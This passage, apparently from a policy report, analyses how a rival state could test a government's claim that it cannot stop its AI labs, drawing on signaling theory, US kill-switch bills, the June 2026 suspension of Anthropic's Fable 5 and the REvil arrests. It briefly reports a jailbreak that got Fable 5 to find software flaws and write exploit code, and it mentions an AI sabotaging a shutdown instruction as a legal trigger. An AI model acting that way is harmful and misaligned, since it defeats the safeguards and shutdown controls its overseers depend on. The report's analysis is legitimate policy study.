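Tied hands and reducible costs have more promise in the model, because they attach a cost to domination. If dominating the rival would cost the aggressive type more than 200, it will not use its advantage. Both types will then accept the arrangement, so the rival is safer but does not learn which type it faces. Such costs separate the types in the model only if the aggressive government would prefer a war now to living with an advantage it could not use, which is an odd assumption. In a dispute over a halt, a rival might likewise be content with a measure that slows the labs whether the government is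 sincere or pretending, but it would still want to know which kind it faced when the measure came up for renewal.

Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could ever be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain by it, and a state with overwhelming power might no longer care what other states thought. The importance of audience costs is in doubt even in ordinary crises. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen confrontations between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them.

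Two problems underlie these results. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem. A government's conduct today is weak evidence of how it will act after a large gain in power, and a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial for a country that AI has made far richer. Yoder similarly argues that rising states in general behave well while others can still restrain them, so their good behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do once nobody can.

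The other problem, type shift, is that a government can change its mind or voters can replace it. Patell and Guest show that a rival should hold back only if the chance of a sincere government turning aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 50 from war and 500 from domination, it can tolerate a chance of at most 10%. Even if a government's signal is honest when sent, the chance of a later change may be too high for the rival to hold back.

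A claim of inability suffers less from the power shift problem than a promise of restraint does, if the government chooses the right kind of action. In the restraint model, both types of government go on to acquire powerful AI, so a signal sent beforehand takes nothing from the aggressive one. But a sincere government that wants a halt can take an action that slows its labs now, and a pretender loses part of the prize as soon as it copies that action. This gives the rival a reason to pay much more attention to an action's effect on the labs than to its effect on the treasury. The size of the slowdown also matters. A pretender that believes its labs are two years ahead might readily accept a one-month delay, since the delay has a small L and may make the rival a good deal more patient.

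The type shift problem applies to AI almost unchanged. A president who fears AI may lose the next election to one who admires it, and the rival then has to treat what it learned about the first as out of date. Yearly spending on inspectors, an installment cost, does little to prove that a government is sincere, but a sudden cut would be an early warning that the government had changed. The model leaves out this use of installment costs. Patell and Guest see similar value in regular diplomacy, which can renew a reassurance that would otherwise become outdated.

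A rival rarely needs certainty. If it doubts that AI can deliver decisive power, or that this country will gain that power first, a modest improvement in trust might be enough to keep it from attacking.

### Signals and indices

*Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes a distinction that the political scientist Robert Jervis drew before Fearon set out his two kinds of cost. In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, Jervis separated signals of intention, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are hard to fake because they take substantial resources or are integral to the actor. A minister's speech about the dangers of AI is a signal. The number of qualified engineers on the regulator's payroll is closer to an index, because the regulator cannot inspect anything without them.

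The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has examples of both. Jervis thought President Kennedy's naval blockade could have been a bluff. Quek notes that just before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to propose a settlement, his military intelligence service reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. That report was evidence of what the United States was getting ready to do, but Khrushchev had other alarming reports at the time, so nobody can say how much this one influenced his decision.

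An index is useful only while it stays connected to what it stands for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signaling theory to the ways AI companies show that their work is beneficial, and considers how hard each signal would be to fake. Rosenstock also warns that once people know a signal earns a reward, the reward may make the signal less reliable. If a rival announced that it judged sincerity by the size of the regulator's staff, a pretending government could hire 200 engineers and give them nothing to do. The rival could keep its criteria secret, but then a sincere government would not know what to show it. A reasonable compromise might be to publish some criteria and keep others secret.

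Yoder observes that a cooperative act is hard to interpret when the receiver cannot tell which issue prompted it. Police might raid a frontier lab because the government fears AI, or because the lab's owner has quarrelled with the president. Either way, the government gives something up and the raid slows the lab. The rival can learn more from how the government treats other labs, especially those whose owners it likes. If those labs keep expanding without interference, fear of AI probably didn't prompt the raid.

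### Full use of the powers a government has

When a government claims it cannot stop its AI labs, its most convincing action is one that slows them, but if it can slow them, its claim starts to look false. Shutting down a large training run, for example, proves that it was able to stop that run. If it can do nothing to the labs, every action it takes has an L of zero and a pretender can copy it, so a completely powerless government could not prove its powerlessness through its own actions.

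Few governments are in that position. Most have some powers that affect AI labs and lack others, so a believable plea will be that the government has done everything the law allows and it was not enough. A rival can check this by finding out which powers the government has and whether it is using them fully.

Several weak actions together can also separate sincere governments from pretenders, even when a single one cannot. Suppose a government has three powers over its labs. Using each power lowers any government's payoff by 20, and a pretender's by another 30 because it loses progress. As before, being believed adds 100, and the numbers are illustrative.

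| Powers used in full | Cost to a sincere government | Cost to a pretender | Who gains by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 50 | Both |
| Two | 40 | 100 | The sincere government; the pretender breaks even |
| Three | 60 | 150 | Only the sincere government |

A pretending government will take one of the three actions if that is enough to convince the rival. If the rival withholds its belief until all three are complete, only a sincere government will find them worth taking. The test would fail if the rival gave too much credit for only one or two actions.

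To apply the test, the rival first checks what the law allows the government to do and how the government has acted in other industries. A government that has closed banks overnight will struggle to argue that it can't close a data center quickly. The rival then estimates how each power would affect the labs if officials used it vigorously, and looks at how far the government went and what stopped it. For example, officials might have the authority to refuse new grid connections and cancel state contracts, but not to forbid a training run. A sincere government would use both powers, and the labs would carry on with the electricity and money they already had. A pretending government might denounce the labs every week but approve a new substation for the largest one. The approval is better evidence of what the government wants than the speeches are, because the government could have refused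 the substation, and refusing would have hurt only a government that wanted the lab to grow.

The test requires only lawful and reasonable effort. Cutting off a whole city's electricity would stop its data centers, but the harm could easily outweigh anything the rival can offer, so even a sincere government would refuse. The rival also should not expect the government to have tax inspectors harass a lab that has paid its taxes.

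A cleverer pretender would use every power on the list, but badly. It could open a case against a lab and argue it feebly, or send inspectors who do not know what to look for. The rival then has to judge how well the government acted, which is harder than checking whether it acted. The best way to do this is to compare these efforts with cases the same government wanted to win. If its lawyers argue well in tax disputes and badly only against AI labs, the difference needs explaining. Ordinary disorder can produce a similar pattern, though, since one ministry may be trying to restrain the labs while another courts their investment. In that case, the rival can look at whether the head of government, once told of the conflict, settles it and in whose favour.

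The rival's reaction to a partial success also affects whether a sincere government keeps trying. Suppose officials use an old permit law against a lab and unexpectedly delay a training run by two months. If the rival replies that this proves the government could have stopped the labs before, a sincere government will learn that it is safer to fail. The rival would do better to treat the delay as evidence of sincerity, add the law to its list of the government's powers, and ask the government to use it again. A willing government has good reason to agree, whereas one that obtained the delay for show will start to raise objections.

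### Adding up the evidence

In the examples so far, an action either exposes a pretender or gives the rival no information. Real evidence is rarely that clear, because the rival can only guess at V, c and L, which vary between governments. Some pretenders will take an action that most would avoid, and some sincere governments will fail to take it. The rival therefore needs a way to combine several pieces of imperfect evidence.

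A rival can weigh each observation by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the government is sincere than if it is pretending. A ratio above 1 favours sincerity, a ratio below 1 favours pretence, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The rival starts with its prior, which is the probability it gave to sincerity before seeing the evidence. It converts the prior to odds, multiplies the odds by each ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

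Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is sincere, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The government then cancels its contracts with its frontier labs, which the rival thinks a sincere government is 1.5 times as likely to do as a pretending one. Later it seizes a large shipment of chips on its way to the labs, which the rival thinks a sincere government is four times as likely to do. Multiplying 0.43 by 1.5 and by 4 gives odds of about 2.57, so the rival now thinks there is a 72% chance that the government is sincere. These ratios and the figures below are illustrative.

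That multiplication is valid only if, for each kind of government, one observation doesn't change the probability of the other. The rival may have overlooked a single cause that could produce both. For example, a government secretly building its own AI lab might cancel the private labs' contracts because it no longer needs those labs, and seize their chips for its own use. To the rival, this would look like a crackdown on the private labs.

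The table imagines 100 sincere governments and 100 pretending ones, and counts how many of them would do each thing.

| Observation | Sincere governments | Pretending governments | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the contracts | 45 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Seizes the chips | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Does both, if the two are unconnected | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Does both, if secret programmes often lead to both | 36 | 18 | 2 |

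The separate ratios, 1.5 and 4, are the same in both versions, but pretenders take both actions together more often in one than in the other. If the two actions are unconnected among pretenders, 6 pretenders in 100 do both, and the joint ratio is 6. If secret programmes are the usual reason pretenders seize chips, 18 in 100 do both, and the joint ratio falls to 2. A rival that starts with a 30% belief that the government is sincere then ends at 46% instead of 72% after seeing the same two events.

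A rival can avoid the error by asking how likely each new observation is from each kind of government, given the earlier ones. Once a pretender has cancelled the contracts, the chance that it also seizes the chips is 18 in 30, or 60%. For a sincere government, the chance is still 80%. The seizure is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely from a sincere government as from a pretender, rather than 4 times. A rival that counts ten news reports of the same crackdown as ten separate observations makes the same mistake on a larger scale, and can become nearly certain because of one event.

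The absence of a seizure is also evidence. By the table's figures, 20 in 100 sincere governments would not seize the chips, compared with 80 in 100 pretenders. If the rival sees no seizure, the likelihood ratio is one quarter, and the rival's estimate that the government is sincere falls from 30% to about 10%. This calculation applies only if the government had the power to seize the chips. If it did not, the ratio is about 1 and the estimate should not change.

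The ratios are judgments, and two competent analysts could disagree widely about them because there are no past pleas about AI labs to count. It is therefore sensible to try a range. With ratios of 1.2 and 2 instead of 1.5 and 4, two independent observations would raise the estimate from 30% to only 51%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. A rival that began at 10% would reach 40% with the original ratios. The calculation also leaves out a government that is neither willing nor able to stop its labs. Such a government would seldom seize chips or cancel contracts, so on this evidence it looks much like a pretender.

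More evidence of the same sort will do little to rule out a secret programme, so the rival has to look for something that such a programme would make less likely. Destruction of the seized chips is a good candidate, since a government with its own lab would want to keep them. Suppose half of the 36 sincere governments that do both would let foreign observers watch the chips being destroyed, and only one of the 18 pretenders would. Seeing the chips destroyed would raise the rival's estimate from 46% to about 89%.

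## New laws and emergency orders

If a government says that the law gives it no power over its AI labs, it can change the law. A rival can then read the statute, count the votes and follow any lawsuits, since most of this information is public. The rival has to read the statute closely, because a law can sound severe and still not restrict the training of new models.

### What a law would let officials stop

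Two American bills from July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary issue emergency orders to AI developers, but which systems they cover and when the secretary could act depend on the wording. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced on 23 July in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A model still in training has no users and earns nothing, so on that description the bill would not cover it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue orders only after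 an incident, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials more power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a lab's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Development includes training, so the bill would supply much of the legal power that American officials would say they lack if they claimed they could not stop the labs.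 The word "imminent" weakens the bill, because a training run might end before officials had proof that the model was about to cause a catastrophe.

Two other bills differ widely in how far they would restrict AI companies. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. None of the four bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

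| Bill | Would it cover training? | Who could order a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | No, only models for sale | The company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a serious incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Nobody would need to, because the pause would apply by law |

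A penalty deters a lab only if it is large compared with what the lab could gain by breaking the law. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the Kill Switch Act's fines as up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If a law on training carried the same top fine, a lab that defied an order for 90 days to finish a run would owe $1.8 billion. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Kahn's June report, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), so the fine would be about 0.2% of the value of a lab that size. A lab that expected to gain a lot from its next model might choose to pay. Criminal penalties would be harder to treat as a business expense. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would impose them on employees who deploy unauthorised systems, though this offence,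 too, is deployment rather than training.

A rival should check a law's exemptions just as closely. The Kill Switch Act would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses. In a law meant to halt training, an academic exemption would let a state university train a model that a company could not, and a defence exemption would let a ministry do the same. A government that was only pretending it could not stop its labs could pass such a law and give up very little.

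The Kill Switch Act would allow audits and on-site inspections, which require engineers who understand the systems they are inspecting. The US government's main testing body for AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to lend technical staff to government evaluators and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This help is useful, but an agency that borrows a lab's engineers and chips to test the lab's models is in a weak position to overrule the lab.

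A rival can learn more from the number of agency staff who can inspect a training run and the amount of compute the agency itself controls than from its total budget, much of which may go on research and published standards. Both are cheap for a rich state. If good engineers cost $500,000 a year each, 200 of them would cost $100 million a year, the same as five days of the Kill Switch Act's top fine.

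### The order against Claude Fable 5

A power that officials have used is better evidence that a government can stop its AI labs than one that is written in law but unused. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's newest models out of use worldwide without a new statute.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past safeguards. With it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy,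 took the concern to senior officials, according to an Axios report relayed by the law firm Steptoe.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

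The legal basis was export control. The United States requires licences for sending certain technology abroad, and under its "deemed export" rule, releasing such technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as sending it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also privately notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security notes that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June letter applied the same tool to a model, so giving any foreign user access became an unlicensed export. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

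It is doubtful that the law stretches that far. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model is an export. A user types a question and reads an answer without seeing the weights or the source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department would probably reply that a foreign lab could question a model enough to train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. But the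 rules already exclude finished software, even though an expert can reverse-engineer that too, with effort. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible overall but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, presumably because members thought existing law did not cover it.

The stated reason was also disputed. The letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak unlocked something close to a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit, though it ran this test itself, in its own defence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls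 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but this rests on anonymous sources.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept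 the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet the terms or circumstances changed.

None of these terms limits training. The licence requirement applied to sending the two models abroad or releasing them to foreigners, and neither of Anthropic's statements mentions any restriction on building new ones. But if the freeze had lasted a year, it could have slowed the next model indirectly, through its effect on the company's staff. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom might be the researchers needed to fix the problem.

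### How far the June order undermines an American plea

After June 2026, Washington could hardly claim that it had no power over its AI labs in general. On a Friday evening that month, the Commerce Department used a licensing requirement under an old statute to take a flagship product away from its users, with no hearing and no written explanation of the danger. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains, expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements for developing or distributing AI models. When a government like this one says it lacks a power, a rival has good reason to ask which other statutes the government's lawyers have tried.

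The case is much weaker evidence that Washington could halt training. Export law covers only exports, and a lab that trains a model in Texas with American engineers and keeps the weights on its own servers has exported nothing. The deemed-export rule could remove foreign researchers from the project, which might hurt it badly, but the rest of the staff could continue. Officials would need some other power to stop the training run itself, and the June letter is not evidence that they have one.

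The order also met little resistance. Anthropic obeyed at once and negotiated, and it had already said in public that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. A lab ordered to abandon a training run that had cost it billions might go to court immediately. One of Anthropic's customers, the American company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had tested them. The order's short duration raises another doubt, because it applied to one company for 18 days, while a halt would have to last for years against the objections of the whole industry.

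Even the worldwide shutdown was partly an accident. The letter concerned foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Law firms have since advised companies to find out the nationality of everyone who uses such models. Once labs can do that reliably, the same letter would leave a model available to some 300 million Americans.

The June order should only slightly change a rival's view of whether Washington can lawfully halt a training run, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the rival had thought this 50% likely. It judges that a government with that power would have issued something like the order 60% of the time in those circumstances, and a government without it 45% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, which raises the estimate to 57%. The rival has, however, seen directly that Washington can get a product withdrawn quickly,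 which is a narrower power.

The order is also weak evidence of what Washington wants. Either a government that fears AI or one that wants to keep the best AI for itself could have barred foreigners from Fable 5. Beijing, in particular, would notice that Chinese citizens were among those shut out. The choice of target makes the motive even less clear. Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use its models without restriction, and Rozenshtein relays reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. As with the police raid on a lab whose owner has quarrelled with the president, the motive may not have been fear of AI.

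If a later American government said it could not stop its labs, its rival could cite the June order and ask officials to use export law to keep foreign researchers away from the weights of models still in training. That would slow the labs, which a government only pretending to be unable to stop them would not want. But a sincere government might also refuse, for fear of losing researchers to its rival. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry whom Kahn quotes, expected the June order to send many Chinese-born researchers home, where they could work for Chinese labs. If the rival stood to gain those researchers, a refusal would be only weak evidence that the government was pretending.

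### Requests, promises and binding rules

The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). He said the United States was ahead and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). If the United States later claimed to have wanted a halt all along, it would have to explain why it cut the review period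 by two-thirds even though the scheme would have placed no legal duty on the labs.

Voluntary measures also matter, because a request from a government that has recently taken action can have nearly the force of an order. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full launch because the government asked it to. Sam Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", but a competitor had just lost its best product overnight. A government that says it has no legal power to halt its labs can still publicly ask them to stop, and ask again if they refuse. Asking is easy, so a request would prove almost nothing, but a rival has reason to doubt a government that says it wants a halt and has never asked for one.

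The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. A company could violate it without breaking the law, so the accord gives officials no new power to compel companies. It could help a government that only pretends it cannot stop its labs, which could show the signed document to a worried rival.

The European Union (EU) has gone further with binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind that frontier labs build. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that grows with the company is harder to ignore than a fixed daily sum. But restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only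 to the European market. A lab that had left that market could go on training in California, so a European government that told Beijing it could not stop the leading American labs would be telling the truth.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI have a similar gap, since they cover services offered to the public but not development work before release. Chinese officials may well have other ways to stop a lab, but a rival could not learn that from these measures. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that laws in New York, California, Illinois and other states will keep setting the standard American companies have to meet. These laws make labs more transparent, which would help a government that later wanted to halt them, but requiring a lab to publish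 a safety plan does not give a government the power to stop a training run.

### Bills that fail

A defeat in the legislature can support a government's claim that it cannot stop its labs, provided that the government really tried to win. A leader who wants a law can spend months pushing for it, trade favours for votes, attach it to a budget or defence bill that the legislature has to pass, and bring it back after a loss. The table gives illustrative figures for 100 sincere governments that lack the power to halt their labs and 100 that only pretend to lack it. The last column assumes that the rival starts out 30% confident that the government is sincere.

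| What happened to the bill | Sincere | Pretending | Likelihood ratio | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader pressed hard and narrowly lost a recorded vote | 50 | 5 | 10 | 81% |
| Someone introduced it and the leader did nothing more | 35 | 50 | 0.7 | 23% |
| Nobody introduced it | 15 | 45 | 0.33 | 13% |

The margin of defeat matters because a government that backs a bill it doesn't want risks seeing it pass. In the earlier example, a pretending government lost 150 if it gave up AI progress. If it backs a bill with a 2% chance of passing, its expected loss is only 3, which is small enough to accept for the sake of the pretense. If the bill has a 40% chance, the expected loss is 60. A heavy defeat that everyone foresaw is therefore much weaker evidence of sincerity than a close one, however passionate the speeches were.

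Most of the American failures of 2026 fall well short of this standard. On 16 September Senator Kennedy asked the Senate to speed up his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, saying that the requirement could reach as far as search engines and software for prescribing drugs. He proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused. The episode shows that one senator was opposed, but not how the other 98 would have voted.

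*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have overridden state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models. Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Talks that collapse in private leave no record of who gave up or over what. If a government cited them as proof that it had tried, its rival could fairly ask to see the draft and to know which terms the president had been ready to accept.

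The White House had meanwhile worked to stop restraints on AI. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. The year before, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later, Trump nonetheless ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, and cut off some broadband money from states with AI laws he considered onerous. Voting to leave states free to regulate AI is a much weaker step than voting for a halt, but the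 US Senate's vote makes it harder to argue that American legislators will tolerate no limits on AI.

The next Congress may produce better evidence. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Even with every Democrat's vote, the bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

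A rival would learn something different from each way the bill could fail. If Congress passed it and Trump vetoed it, the bill's supporters in Congress could truthfully say that they lacked the power to stop the labs, but Trump could not. If a president campaigned for the bill and it fell three votes short of 60, his claim that he could not stop the labs would be largely believable. It would be less believable if his party kept the filibuster so that the bill would fail, because a simple majority of senators can change that rule and the party would be choosing not to.

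### Orders that courts strike down

Governments can also lose in court, and how well they defended the case then matters as much as the result. The clearest example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February and March 2026 the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck these measures down, holding that they unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and violated the statute on supply-chain risks.

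*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's case as remarkably thin. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers conceded procedural errors by officials and backed away from the main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models once they were inside military systems. A few days before the ban, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed invoking a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Right after the ban, his department kept negotiating a contract with the company.

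A government could not use this defeat to show that judges prevent it from restraining AI, because the dispute began when the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's models. Lin also found that the officials had shown no urgency that would justify skipping a hearing, which suggests that the court might have treated an order issued in a real, well-documented emergency differently. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington had refused Anthropic's request to suspend a related designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

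A government that sincerely wanted to halt training would take the steps that were missing here. It would write down its reasons and technical evidence before it acted, apply the order to every lab above the same threshold, and offer a prompt hearing. If a judge still blocked the order, it would appeal, ask a higher court to keep the order in force during the appeal, and issue a new version that fixed the defects the judge had found. A foreign embassy could read all of this in court filings. A government that was only pretending could easily issue a first order drafted to fail, but each corrected version would risk being upheld.

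## Investigations, prosecutions and penalties

A law against dangerous training targets nobody in particular until an official enforces it, so charging a company or its leaders is usually more informative than passing the law. To bring charges, the government has to choose a target and use political capital to overcome its lawyers, investors and allies in the legislature. Outsiders can also wait for a prosecution to end in a conviction, acquittal, settlement or withdrawal, whereas a law can go unused for years without clearly failing.

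Opening a case takes little effort, though, so a rival should look for steps that a pretending government would be reluctant to take. The state loses something by convicting a defendant who matters to it. Public evidence lets foreigners check whether the charge matches the harm. A sentence is more convincing once the defendant has served it, because a leader can quietly undo a conviction. In October 2025, for example, President Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty two years earlier. Finally, the activity named in the charge should stop and not resume under another company's name. By these standards, jailing the head of research at the country's best AI lab is much stronger evidence than jailing the sales manager of a minor one, because the government gives up progress that a pretender would want to keep.

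### Russia and the REvil arrests

REvil was a gang that used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Its victims included the meat processor JBS and the software supplier Kaseya. In June 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin set up a group of experts on ransomware, which American officials used to pass on information about suspects in Russia. On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had arrested 14 members of the gang at Washington's request. Officers seized 20 expensive cars and cash worth about $6.7 million, according to Krebs on Security (2022). IBM researchers had estimated that the gang earned more than $120 million in 2020 alone.

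The FSB declared that the REvil hacking gang had "ceased to exist", according to Inquirer's *Russia arrests, dismantles REvil hacking group at US request*. But REvil had already gone offline in 2021, after police from several countries hacked its systems. Outsiders could therefore learn little about Russia from the gang's silence after the arrests.

In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), the official welcomed the arrests and credited Biden's diplomacy. The official said that one of the 14 men arrested had carried out the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages in the United States, and expected Russia to bring the men to justice. The official also said that Washington saw no connection between the arrests and Ukraine, on whose border Russia had massed about 100,000 troops. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder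 of the security firm CrowdStrike, disagreed and called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy", an offer of further cooperation if the United States held back severe sanctions over an invasion.

Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later, the expert group stopped meeting, and the case shrank. By May 2022 prosecutors could accuse the suspects only of using card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States (CyberScoop, *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports*, 2022). *The FBI tried in vain* (Dissent, 2023) translates a report by the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the final charges. Eight men faced 24 counts of making and selling counterfeit payment cards, and the alleged leader, Daniil Puzyrevsky, was also charged over malicious software. The case file listed no victims or damage.

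A military court in St Petersburg convicted four of the REvil defendants in October 2024 and sentenced them to between four and a half and six years in a penal colony, according to Greig's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released immediately because their detention since early 2022 counted towards the sentence. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that their case was unrelated to the gang's famous ransomware attacks.

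Events supported Alperovitch's view more than the official's, though they do not settle the matter. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy expert in Moscow, told CyberScoop that police would naturally need evidence from abroad when all the victims were abroad, even if this looked like an excuse. American cooperation had ended for reasons unconnected with the case, and several years in a Russian prison is real punishment, whatever the charge. The arrests are still poor evidence that Moscow wanted to end ransomware, but much better evidence that it could find and detain the people responsible when it chose to. That would count heavily against any later claim that it could not.

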